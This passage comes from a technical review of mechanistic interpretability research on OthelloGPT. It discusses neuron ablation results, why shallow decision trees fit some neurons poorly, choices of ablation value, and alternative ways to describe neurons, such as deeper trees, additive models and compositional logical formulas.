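The table gives the results for all 60 squares and for the 48 outside the middle 4×4. A logit is a move's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The "below" rows give the share of cases in which the square's probability fell below 10%, 5% or 1% of its original value.

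| Measure | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Ratio | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 1.8 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 1.85 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Below 10% | 28.7% | 9.4% | 3.1 | 34.4% | 7.9% | 4.4 |
| Below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 3.1 | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 3.9 | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10 |

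The effect is larger in the target positions on every measure, which is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the moves their rules describe. In a position with ten legal moves, each move starts with a probability of about 0.10, so a fall of 0.057 removes over half of it. When Lin and colleagues ablated pattern neurons one at a time, the average fall was about 0.015.

The paper's abstract reports an "approximately 5-10 fold" stronger degradation. That range fits only two of the measures, the 5% and 1% thresholds, and only for the 48 squares. Across all 60 squares, every ratio is below 4. The most direct measure, the fall in probability, is about twice as large for the target as for the control in both sets.

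The thresholds give higher ratios because they count only large falls, so the same data can show a twofold ratio in the average and a tenfold ratio at a strict threshold. Dropping to 10% of the original probability takes a fall of about 2.3 in the logit, and dropping to 1% takes about 4.6. Suppose the falls were normally distributed, with an average of 1.6 for the target, 0.7 for the control, and a standard deviation of 1.5 for both. A fall of more than 2.3 would then be 2.2 times as common in the target positions as in the control positions, and a fall of more than 4.6 would be 4.9 times as common.

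Singh and colleagues analysed the 48 squares separately after finding that the neurons had a less specific effect on the 12 squares around the centre. They suggest that the model's behaviour overlaps more among those 12. Including them lowers the target rate for the 1% threshold from 7.7% to 5.8% and doubles the control rate, so the ablation may have done as much damage there in the control positions as in the target positions. The exact rates for the 12 squares cannot be calculated from these averages, because if all squares counted equally in a single run, the total for 48 squares at 7.7% would exceed the total for all 60 at 5.8%. Perhaps squares with more test positions counted for more, or the second analysis used a new random assignment of patterns.

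The geometry of the board may help explain the difference. Three-square patterns run in all eight directions from each of the 12 squares, but in at most five from any other playable square. A move near the centre is therefore more likely to be legal along another line too. The procedure excluded positions that contained both chosen patterns, but patterns other than the target could still make the move legal.

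### Why legal-move accuracy hardly changes

After the ablation, the model's lists of legal moves were still almost entirely correct. In the target positions, accuracy fell from 99.996% to 99.4% for all 60 squares and from 99.995% to 99.8% for the 48 squares. In the control positions, it fell to 99.7% for all 60 and 99.9% for the 48.

Singh and colleagues count a prediction as correct if, in a position with K legal moves, the K highest-scoring moves are all legal. Illegal moves start with almost no probability, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above all of them, which leaves the measured accuracy unchanged.

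They give three examples in which the ablation lowered the logit of D1, a legal move:

| Logit of D1 after ablation | Comparison with illegal moves | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 4.05 | well above the others shown, at 2.19 | correct |
| 2.60 | just above the others shown, at 2.26 | correct |
| 1.61 | below some of them | incorrect |

The logit in the first example had been 8.56. The fall of 4.5 cuts D1's probability to roughly 1% of its original value but does not change the accuracy score, which is why Singh and colleagues added the three threshold measures.

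### What survives the ablation

In 71% of the target positions across all 60 squares, the move kept at least 10% of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting these moves besides the neurons they studied.

Ablation had a more complete effect in a transformer trained on Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found 91 neurons in the last MLP block that each detect when only one digit can go in a particular cell. Most cells have one such neuron, and ten have two. On boards with two such cells, they ablated the neuron or neurons for one of them. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. In OthelloGPT, logits fell by only 1.6 to 1.9, even though Singh and colleagues removed all the neurons that the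 lookup returned.

Some of the probability that OthelloGPT still gives the move after the ablation may come from other neurons that were active all along and whose behavior didn't change. They may have responded to another pattern that made the move legal, or the lookup may have missed them because their rules contained conditions left over from the tree's layout. Some may have had no good rule.

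Other components may also compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer in a language model increased the effect of another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a well-known case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

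When researchers remove one component at a time, they can't distinguish a backup that is idle in the intact model from an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each candidate's effect with the three main heads in place and again with them removed, and ranked the candidates by how much their effect grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Researchers could make the same comparison in OthelloGPT by removing the neurons that match a target pattern and testing which others become more important.

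*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a model can appear to repair itself without any component switching on. If a later component always opposes an earlier one, weakening the earlier signal also weakens the opposition, so the output falls by less than expected. In four language models, the researchers gradually varied the signal of the main neurons instead of deleting it. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

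Layer 7 of OthelloGPT could work this way, since its pattern neurons mostly suppress legal moves. Suppose neurons in layers 5 and 6 raise the logit of C0 by 3, and this causes a layer-7 neuron to lower it by 1. Removing the earlier neurons takes away both effects, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. Singh and colleagues' results cannot distinguish this from idle backups or from neurons that were working in parallel.

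### Maar's test of flipping rules

Maar's 2025 test examined an earlier step, in which the model updates its internal board after a capture. The test kept only the neurons assigned to flipping rules and fixed all the others at their averages. The idea for it came from one game in which attention in layer 1 wrote "D3 is mine" into the residual stream, and the MLP block of the same layer then wrote "D3 is flipped" and "D3 is theirs". Maar traced this change to L1N1411, the neuron for captures along the diagonal that ends at C2.

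Each of his rules specifies how many discs flip, so neuron L1N1411 covers three of them, because captures from F5, G6 and H7 flip two, three and four discs respectively.

He assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule held than when it didn't. He chose 0.17 because it is roughly the depth of GELU's dip below zero, so he expected such a difference to mean that the neuron was positive when the rule held and negative otherwise. But the test also passes neurons that are strongly active either way, such as one that averages 1.0 without the rule and 1.2 with it. Most rules had few or no neurons, while some had a great many, especially in later layers.

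Maar scored the altered model on the squares that the intact model started or stopped marking as flipped in each layer, checking whether the altered model marked them the same way. The altered model beat the baseline, in which every neuron was set to its average, only in the later layers, where his loose threshold had left many neurons unchanged.

The method worked in the original example with L1N1411, but this was the only case he had checked thoroughly, so he could not rule out a bug. He later thought he should have picked some rules at random and checked their neurons in example positions before running the full experiment.

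### Contributing and being enough

Singh and colleagues removed the neurons that matched a rule, which tests whether those neurons contribute. Maar kept only the matching neurons, which tests whether they are enough by themselves.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the difference with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one destroys the output, but restoring only one to a disabled circuit doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, removing one has no effect, but restoring one brings the output back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves in general that removal misses parts of an OR gate and restoration misses parts of an AND gate.

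| The output depends on | Remove only A | Keep only A |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | output lost | output lost |
| A OR B | output survives | output survives |

A sum of many small contributions can behave like an AND. Suppose the model marks D3 as flipped when the evidence for a flip exceeds 2. In some position, L1N1411 adds 1 and the other neurons together add 1.5, for a total of 2.5. Without L1N1411, the total is 1.5, so the model no longer marks D3 as flipped. If we keep L1N1411 active but fix the other neurons at their averages, which add up to 0.5, the total is again 1.5, so L1N1411 cannot produce the result alone.

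The two findings are therefore compatible. They also concern different tasks, since Singh and colleagues measured legal moves and Maar measured flips on the internal board. Maar's result is evidence against the stronger claim that a few neurons following simple flipping rules are enough to update the board, but it is weak evidence because his method of assigning neurons was loose. A new test could use the trees to select neurons more strictly, since the trees' facts include which discs have just flipped.

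### Zero, average or resting value

Singh and colleagues set neurons' activations to zero in the 60-square test, while Maar used averages. The choice matters because some neurons' activations are not near zero when their pattern is absent. Lin and colleagues found neurons with a non-zero activation at every move of every game.

The calculation that Ahmad and colleagues use to compare ablations can be adapted to a neuron with a rule. If the neuron outputs a_on when its pattern is present and a_off when it is absent, setting it to v removes this share of the pattern's signal:

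share removed = (a_on − v) / (a_on − a_off)

A share of 1 means the ablation has the same effect on the neuron as removing the pattern from the board. The table applies this measure to three made-up neurons that are each on in 10% of positions. It shows how much each ablation changes the activation, as a multiple of the difference between the neuron's on and off activations. The neuron is off in the control positions.

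| Activation when off and on | Zero, target | Zero, control | Average, target | Average, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.16 and 0.84 | −0.84 | +0.16 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| 0.35 and 2.48 | −1.16 | −0.16 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | −3.00 | −2.00 | −0.90 | +0.10 |

For the last neuron, setting the activation to zero removes three times the pattern's signal in the target positions and twice the pattern's signal in the control positions, where the pattern is absent. The probability could then fall in both groups even though the rule is exactly right. If Singh and colleagues ablated neurons of this kind, this may explain part of the control effect they measured.

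Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that an ablation deletes information that later parts of the model need and may also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the replacement constant that did the least damage. On the task with Mary and John, for the typical component, this constant did only 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the component's average value. Most of the apparent importance of these components under the usual ablations therefore came from the value that replaced them.

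Setting a neuron to its average has a clearer meaning than setting it to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that using the average deletes the information that varies across the data but keeps whatever is constant. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting neurons to zero did significantly less damage in image-recognition networks than setting them to their average. A neuron that is either fully on or fully off may also never take its average value in a real game.

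Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose ablating a neuron by setting it to its most common value instead of to zero or its average. When they ablated half the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model, its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the average and 48.0% with zero. In an image model, the three methods did not differ significantly. The experiments did not include MLP neurons.

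If a neuron follows a rare pattern, its most common activation should be close to its activation when the pattern is absent. Setting the neuron to that value in the 60-square test would remove the pattern's signal from the target positions and barely change the neuron in the control positions where it is off. Any remaining fall in the control positions would then have to come mainly from neurons that respond to both patterns, or from errors in the rules.

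## Why many neurons do not fit a shallow tree

Once trained, OthelloGPT always produces the same activations for the same list of moves, so none of the variance that a tree leaves unexplained is random noise. Either the 320 facts leave out something the neuron depends on, or they are sufficient but a depth-4 tree can't express how the neuron combines them.

To separate these two cases, one could fit a much more flexible model, such as the average of many deep trees, to the same facts. If that model predicts a neuron almost perfectly on new games, the facts are sufficient and the small tree is too simple. If it also does badly, the list of facts is probably incomplete.

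Singh and colleagues list several possible causes among their method's limitations: ANDs of five or more facts, continuous features, dependence on earlier moves, and computations that groups of neurons carry out together. No published study appears to have sorted OthelloGPT's low-scoring neurons by these causes.

### Rules that are too long

A board pattern with n opposing discs involves n + 2 facts, so a pattern with three or more opposing discs doesn't fit on one path of a depth-4 tree. Of the 960 patterns that can occur in play, 428 (45%) are that long:

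| Opposing discs | Facts needed | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 304 |
| 2 | 4 | 228 |
| 3 | 5 | 180 |
| 4 | 6 | 132 |
| 5 | 7 | 80 |
| 6 | 8 | 36 |

A tree can still score well on a pattern that involves more facts than it can test. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 in the 20 of 1,000 positions where five facts all hold, and 0 otherwise. A tree that tests only four of the facts predicts the neuron's average output over the positions that pass. Its R-squared is 0.71 if 28 positions pass and 0.49 if 40 do. For a rare pattern, R-squared is roughly the share of passing positions in which the neuron fires, so it stays high when the first four facts make the fifth likely.

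Two patterns of the shortest kind also need more than four questions if they start on the same square. The second made-up neuron from the section on fitting trees fires when C0 is legal along a diagonal or along a row. One path through an exact tree for it is:

1. Is C0 empty? Yes.
2. Is D1 theirs? Yes.
3. Is E2 mine? No, so the diagonal pattern is incomplete.
4. Is C1 theirs? Yes.
5. Is C2 mine? The neuron fires if the answer is yes.

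In some positions, the outcome is not determined until the tree has tested all five squares, whatever order it tests them in. Each further line adds at least two squares, so three lines into C0 need a depth of 7 and four lines need 9.

However, the depth-4 tree for this neuron had an R-squared of 0.91, because only 50 of the 1,000 positions reached the leaf that needed a fifth question. One extra pattern is therefore unlikely to push a neuron's R-squared below 0.7. The depth limit matters more for a neuron that covers many patterns or mostly long ones.

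The pattern neurons that Lin and colleagues found allow a direct test of why a shallow tree fits poorly. The facts that activate these neurons are already known, so if a depth-4 tree fits one of them poorly, the cause must be the length of the rule or variation in how strongly the neuron fires. For other neurons, researchers could add facts such as "C0 is legal along the row", which replace the questions about a whole line with one question, and see whether the tree's score rises.

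### Graded responses

The GELU curve is nearly a straight line for large positive inputs. A neuron whose weighted sum stays in that range outputs that sum almost unchanged, so its activation rises a little with each fact that is true.

Suppose a neuron's activation is

a = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈

where each x is 1 if a certain fact about a square holds and 0 if it doesn't. The facts are independent, and each is true half the time. Each then contributes a variance of 0.25, for a total of 2. When a position reaches a leaf, a depth-4 tree has asked about at most four of the facts. The other four still vary freely and leave a variance of 4 × 0.25 = 1. R-squared can therefore be no higher than 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, whichever questions the tree asks. A linear model with a weight of 1 for each fact has an R-squared of 1.

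With m such facts, the limit for a depth-4 tree is 4/m. That is 0.8 for five facts and 0.67 for six, so a neuron that adds up only six equally important facts falls below the 0.7 cut-off. Unequal weights raise the limit because a fact's contribution to the variance depends on the square of its weight. If four of the eight facts had a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, a tree that split on the heavier four would reach 0.8.

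Purely additive neurons can't be typical of OthelloGPT, because the trees consistently had higher R-squared values than lasso. A minority could still be additive. One could find them by comparing the two methods on each neuron, preferably using its weighted sum before GELU is applied.

How R-squared rises with tree depth is another clue. In the additive example, each new question adds 0.125. For the made-up neuron that fires only when C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, the last question, which completes the rule, adds the most.

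### Facts missing from the list

A tree can use only the facts that researchers give it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review that covers board-game models, warns that a supplied list of properties can omit features and include concepts that the model encodes poorly.

Some neurons mainly track the move number, which the trees' inputs contain only indirectly, through the count of empty squares. Every move fills one square, so the number of moves played is 60 minus the number of empty squares. A linear model could compute this exactly by adding up the "empty" facts, but a depth-4 tree can check only four squares on a path.

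Four squares are enough for a depth-4 tree to approximate the stage of the game. If the squares filled up in random order and a neuron's activation rose in proportion to the move number, the tree would have an R-squared of about 0.69. The fit should be better in real games, because corners and edges tend to fill late and so indicate the stage more reliably. A neuron that tracks the move number could therefore pass the cut-off with a rule that seems to be about particular squares. A neuron active only from move 20 to move 25 would be much harder to fit.

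The same kind of substitution happens in chess. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that castling rights (whether a player may still make a certain king-and-rook move) correlate with the move number and the form of the game record, and that probes for them score 0.89 even on an untrained chess transformer.

The trees' inputs also omit every move before the latest one, although the model has this information from the start. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traced this information through the eight attention heads of layer 0. One head mainly brings in the move played one turn ago, and another brings in the move played two turns ago. Other heads cover longer stretches of the game, and some of them read only one player's moves.

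The board shows that someone has played on a square but not when. For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire if C5 was the move two turns ago. One question would describe this neuron perfectly if that fact were on the list. Otherwise, the tree might use the question of whether C5 is occupied, and the answer stays yes for the rest of the game. If C5 is occupied for half of a 60-move game, the neuron fires in one of those 30 positions, and the question has an R-squared of about 0.02.

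Adding the move number and the last few moves to the list and refitting the trees at the same depth would test for either omission. A much better fit on new games would show that the neuron depends on the added facts or on something closely related to them.

### An unfinished board

Neurons in the early layers read the residual stream while the model is still computing the board. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar measured how accurately a linear probe reads the occupied squares in each layer at each move. In every layer, accuracy is very high up to a certain move and then falls. An early neuron might therefore follow the same rule throughout a game but appear to break it in later positions, where the board it reads is wrong.

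Such errors lower a tree's R-squared even when the tree tests for the right pattern. Suppose a neuron fires whenever the model's internal board contains a certain pattern, which happens in 100 of 1,000 positions. The true board also contains the pattern in 100 positions, but only 80 positions are in both sets. A tree that tests the true board for the pattern without error then has an R-squared of 0.60.

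The model's own board may also contain intermediate values. The attention pattern hardly changes from game to game (its variance averaged 0.0007 over 200 games), so a head adds something close to a fixed weighted average of what it reads from earlier positions. In one game Maar describes, the model had the wrong colour for D3 at move 18, but at move 19 attention in layer 1 restored the right one, mostly using information from move 16, when the disc had flipped. A neuron that reads such an average may respond more or less strongly depending on how recently a disc flipped, but the trees' list records flips only for the latest move.

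*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) suggests that the model is most likely to get squares wrong when they don't affect which moves are legal next. In its theory, a transformer represents these squares less well, all else being equal, because learning to predict the next move does not directly improve their representation. In a transformer trained on random Othello games, the direct influence of this learning was positive for squares that affected the legal moves and indistinguishable from zero for the others. An error on a square that doesn't affect the legal moves does little harm to the prediction, but it lowers the score of a tree that tests the square.

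Trees given probe readings did no better than trees given the true board. This is the main evidence that errors or intermediate values in the model's board do not explain most of the poor fits. If they did, the probe readings should have helped, especially since they were numbers and let the trees separate a strong reading of "theirs" from a weak one.

This argument is weaker for layers 0 to 4 than for the later layers, because an overall comparison could hide a gain limited to some early neurons. A sharper test would use only positions where a probe trained on the neuron's layer misreads a square in the neuron's rule. If the neuron's activation in those positions matches the probe's reading rather than the true board, the unfinished board representation is the cause of the poor fit.

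### Several meanings in one neuron

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons in many networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different kinds of feature. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active.

Two neurons, for example, can encode three unrelated board patterns:

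| Pattern present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C0 is legal along a diagonal | on | on |
| F7 is legal along a row | on | off |
| A5 is legal down a column | off | on |

Later layers can distinguish the patterns by using the activations of both neurons, but this works only if the patterns seldom occur together. When F7 and A5 are both legal along these lines, both neurons are on, and the result is the same as for the diagonal pattern for C0.

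Neuron 1 responds to two features, each of which may be a simple AND:

(C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine) OR (F7 is empty AND F6 is theirs AND F5 is mine)

Suppose the row and diagonal features each occur in 50 of 1,000 positions, never together, and the neuron outputs 2 for either and 0 otherwise. A depth-4 tree might first test whether D1 is theirs. If it isn't, the three remaining tests are enough to check the row. If it is, the tree needs two of those tests to finish checking the diagonal, and the one left is too few to check the row. If D1 is theirs in 400 positions and the row pattern is equally common whatever is on D1, the tree misses 20 of the 50 row firings, giving an R-squared of about 0.79.

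Two equally common features might therefore pass the cut-off, but a third feature of the same length would not fit. If the answers about D1 and the first square of the row are both "no", the tree has only two questions left to check a feature with three facts.

Many weak features can lower a shallow tree's R-squared as much as a few strong ones. If a neuron's main rule contributes 0.36 to its variance and dozens of unrelated features together contribute another 0.25, a tree that captures only the main rule, even perfectly, has an R-squared of 0.36/0.61, or about 0.59.

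It is unclear how much superposition there is in OthelloGPT's neurons. Layers 4 to 6 contain 6,144 neurons for the 960 possible board patterns, enough for several neurons per pattern. Sharing neurons between patterns is therefore less necessary in these layers, but still possible. The early layers may have more features to compute, since the same board can arise from many different move orders.

A deeper tree would better fit both a neuron with several meanings and a neuron that follows one long rule, so depth alone can't identify superposition. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a more specific approach for language models. It uses a language model to propose broad explanations of the texts that strongly activate a neuron, breaks those explanations into simpler parts, and groups the parts into separate meanings. It then refines the description of each meaning using the neuron's measured activations.

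In Othello, researchers could take the positions where a neuron fires strongly, group them by their board facts, and fit a small tree to each group. If the trees gave good rules about unrelated parts of the board, that would suggest the neuron has several meanings. But if the same move is legal in two groups, because of a row in one and a diagonal in the other, one rule with two alternatives would describe them better.

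### Work spread over many neurons

A neuron may also have no useful description by itself because it is part of a larger pattern of activity. For an extreme example, suppose 100 neurons each respond to the same 100 independent facts, each true half the time, with weights of equal size but varying sign. If the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal and their inputs stay on the linear part of the GELU curve, a later layer can recover any fact exactly from a weighted sum of the neurons. But a depth-4 tree for a single neuron has an R-squared of at most 4/100, or 0.04.

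In this example, the simple descriptions apply to combinations of neurons. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a network's representations need not line up with individual neurons, and that some may span several layers. Neurons in OthelloGPT do produce some effects together. L1N421 supplied less than half of the change at C4 that Lin and colleagues traced, but it still had a readable rule of its own, so a neuron that produces only part of an effect can still be easy to describe.

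One could test whether a group of neurons is a better unit to describe than a single neuron by adding up what the group writes along one probe direction, such as "C4 is theirs", and fitting a tree to the total. The group is the better unit if the tree predicts this total much better than trees predict the separate activations. L1N421 and the two other neurons that shift squares below A4 would be an obvious first group to try.

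Singh and colleagues also cite Maar's work as evidence of "flip" circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next without following rules. But the copying Maar describes happens in attention, which a tree for an MLP neuron doesn't model. This copying can affect a neuron's activation through its inputs, but it doesn't show that the neuron itself lacks a rule.

Layer 7 may combine several of these problems. Singh and colleagues found that simple rules don't describe it easily. If it levels the scores of legal moves, the size of its correction depends on how many patterns make a move legal. For example, if neurons in layers 5 and 6 add 3 to a move's score for every pattern, layer 7 has to subtract 6 from the score of a move with three patterns to match that of a move with one. Counting the patterns along three lines requires checking at least seven squares, and the correction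 also depends on any errors from earlier layers.

This could explain why layer 7 is hard to fit even though Lin and colleagues found neurons there that match board patterns. If a layer-7 neuron has a high F1 score but a low R-squared, its patterns predict when it is active but not the size of the correction.

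## Other ways to explain the neurons that trees miss

A neuron that a depth-4 tree fits poorly may still be described well in another way. The alternatives below still describe OthelloGPT's own neurons, but with other methods. Most start from the same table of activations and board facts as the trees.

| Description | What comes out | Failure it addresses | Use on game-playing transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
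| Deeper tree | up to 256 leaves at depth 8 | long rules | on-or-off trees for OthelloGPT |
| Forest | the average of many trees | any mixture of the listed facts | none known |
| Additive model | one weight per fact | graded responses | lasso for OthelloGPT |
| Tree with richer facts | a short tree about lines, earlier moves or the move number | missing facts, long rules | partial |
| Formula for each activation range | several logical formulas | weak and strong responses with different causes | none known |
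| Description in words | a sentence | facts that nobody listed | none known |
| Rule about ablation | the cases where removing the neuron matters | neurons that fire but have no effect | none known |
| Attention circuit | an account of what reaches the neurons | dependence on earlier moves | one study of OthelloGPT |

### Deeper trees and forests

A tree of depth 8 can test eight facts on one path. This is enough for any single board pattern in Othello, because the longest patterns involve eight squares. It is also enough for three of the shortest patterns starting on the same square, which need seven tests, but not for four, which need nine. If a neuron adds up m independent, equally important facts, the highest possible R-squared rises from 4/m to 8/m.

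Some deep trees are easy to read. An exact tree for one eight-square pattern has nine leaves, one where all eight facts hold and one for each question that can be answered "no", and its rule is a single AND of eight facts. An exact tree for a neuron that adds up eight facts needs all 256 leaves. If that neuron counts as on when at least five of the facts hold, the shortest OR-of-ANDs rule has 56 ANDs of five facts each, although eight weights would describe the neuron exactly. Capping the number of leaves instead of the depth would allow the first tree and rule out the second.

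Singh and colleagues fitted depth-8 binary trees to OthelloGPT's neurons, but only to find out how many games the fitting needs. They did not compare these trees with depth-4 trees, so it is unclear how many more neurons the deeper trees would capture.

A random forest fits many trees, each to a different random sample of the positions, and averages their predictions. It usually predicts better than a single tree because the average depends less on which of two similar questions any one tree chose. But no single path determines the prediction, so the forest can't be read as a rule. With 100 trees of depth 8, up to 800 answers affect each prediction. Rewriting the forest as one tree could require a leaf for every combination of leaves from its trees. Two depth-4 trees have up to 256 such combinations, and ten have up to about a trillion. A forest is therefore more useful for testing whether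 the listed facts are sufficient than for describing a neuron.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each input a separate contribution and sums them. A yes/no fact can contribute only one weight, so an additive model of the 320 facts is the linear model that Singh and colleagues fitted with lasso. That model had lower R-squared values than the trees, but two extensions might do better.

The first applies GELU to the sum:

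p = GELU(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₂₀x₃₂₀)

The neuron itself has this form, except that it sums the 512 numbers of the rescaled residual stream instead of 320 facts. If the residual stream contained only a direction for each fact, and the rescaling were constant, this model would fit every neuron exactly. A poor fit would then mean that the neuron depends on something else, such as an earlier move or a square that the transformer represents incorrectly. This model can describe both a neuron that adds up many facts and one that fires only when three facts all hold.

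The second extension adds a weight for each pair of facts. For the made-up three-fact neuron from the comparison with lasso, this raises the highest possible R-squared from 0.43 to 0.86. But 320 facts form 51,040 pairs, so fitting needs a strong penalty to keep the list short.

Both extensions produce weights that a reader has to add up to find out which positions turn the neuron on, which is easy with three weights but not with forty. No published study appears to have tried either extension on OthelloGPT.

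### Giving the tree better facts

Another option is to keep the tree shallow and let each question cover more. "C0 is legal along the row" is true when any board pattern starts on C0 and runs along the row, however many discs it captures. There are 304 such facts, one for each playable square and each direction with room for a capture, and together they cover all 960 possible patterns. The made-up neuron that fires when C0 is legal along the diagonal or the row needed five questions about single squares. With line facts it needs two:

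1. Is C0 legal along the diagonal? If so, the neuron fires.
2. If not, is C0 legal along the row? The neuron fires if the answer is yes.

The move number would help in a similar way. A tree could describe a neuron active only from move 20 to move 25 with two questions, "Is the move number at least 20?" and "Is it at most 25?". Facts about earlier moves would add 60 inputs for each step back in the game.

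Richer facts can also make a neuron seem more exact than it is. For example, a neuron might fire in 200 of 1,000 positions, whenever C0 is empty and C1 is theirs, regardless of what lies beyond C1. If the row is a legal capture in 160 of those positions, the single question "Is C0 legal along the row?" has an R-squared of 0.76. The neuron would pass the 0.7 cut-off as a detector of legal moves, although it depends on only two squares. Keeping the single-square facts on the list lets the tree correct this with further questions, but the greedy search might still choose the question about the row first.

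Researchers studying game-playing transformers have tried only parts of this idea. Singh and colleagues built trees on probe readings. Zhang's trees could use several previous moves, but they described sparse features rather than neurons.

### Searching for a formula directly

A tree's rule can contain conditions that come only from the order of its questions. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, avoided this by searching for a logical formula directly. They treated each neuron as either on or off. In their image network, a neuron counted as on at the 0.5% of image locations where its activation was highest. They then combined labels such as "water" and "blue" with AND, OR and NOT to find the formula that best matched those locations.

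They scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU), which is the Jaccard index again, this time between the cases where the neuron is on and the cases where the formula is true. IoU and F1 always rank a neuron's formulas in the same order, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). An F1 of 0.7 corresponds to an IoU of 0.54.

Mu and Andreas used a beam search because there are too many formulas to try them all. At each step, the search extends the ten best formulas so far by one label in every allowed way, then keeps the ten best results. In an image network with 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. The longer formulas also corrected some misleading labels. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", but its ten-label formula showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

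These scores are far below those of the best trees for OthelloGPT, since an IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.18. Mu and Andreas suggest that the remaining behaviour could be noise, misclassification by the neuron, or concepts missing from the labels.

For Othello, the search would need one change, because adding one fact at a time can produce "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine" but can't join this AND to a second complete AND for the row. In every formula built this way, the last fact added can determine the result by itself. "C0 is empty" can do this for the made-up neuron with two patterns, but once C0 is empty, no single fact about the other four squares determines whether the neuron fires. In the example with 1,000 positions, the neuron is on in 135 and the diagonal pattern accounts for 80 of them, so the diagonal formula alone has an IoU of 0.59. Line facts would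 solve the problem, because "C0 is legal along the diagonal OR C0 is legal along the row" contains only two facts.

Beam search can also miss the best formula among those it is able to build, because it discards formulas that score poorly early on. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula within limits on length and form. It calculates the highest score that any extension of a formula could reach, and drops the formula if another is already guaranteed to score higher. In three image networks with overlapping labels, 9%, 23% and 39% of the beam-search formulas differed from the optimal ones. For the neurons where the two searches disagreed, the optimal formulas scored only slightly higher, with average IoU rising from 0.073 to 0.077 in one network and by similar amounts in the others.

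Some of the differences changed an explanation's meaning but not its score. One beam-search result was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The data could not support that claim because no image contained both. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but doesn't suggest this.

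A search that guarantees optimal results may take too long for OthelloGPT. With overlapping labels, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron. At that rate, a layer of 2,048 neurons would take 137 days if they were processed one after another. The search slows down further when few data points have exactly one label, and no Othello position would have only one, because at least 64 facts are true of each position.

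### Separate formulas for weak and strong activations

A single on-or-off formula does not describe the activations below the threshold. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) groups each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searches for a formula of up to three labels for each range. One neuron in an image network responded to streets in all five ranges, with the settings becoming more specific as the activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

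They inspected 128 neurons by hand across their full activation range and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. Both figures depend on human judgement about which labels are related.

In 93% of neurons, the formula for the lowest activation range was a default such as "black OR blue OR grey", which covers nearly every image and so is not a useful description. La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula in every range of untrained networks. Running the search on an untrained OthelloGPT would show which formulas are defaults for that model. In a layer that allowed negative activations, the default formulas appeared in the range around zero. Many of OthelloGPT's activations should fall in a similar range, because GELU outputs values near zero when a pattern is absent.

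The method would suit a neuron that outputs 2.48 when all three facts of a pattern hold and 0.35 when exactly two do. One AND would describe the strong range, and three would describe the weak range, one for each fact that could be missing. A regression tree's leaf averages contain much of the same information. Sorting the leaves into three groups instead of two would give separate rules for weak and strong activations without a new search.

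Separate activation ranges don't help with a neuron that adds up many facts. If eight facts contribute equally, the middle range contains the positions where exactly four hold, and describing them takes 70 ANDs. Ranges also can't separate two board patterns that activate a neuron equally strongly. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that most of the GPT-2 neurons it examined with several meanings had a distinct average activation for each concept and limited overlap, but at least one had completely overlapping activations.

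### Descriptions in words

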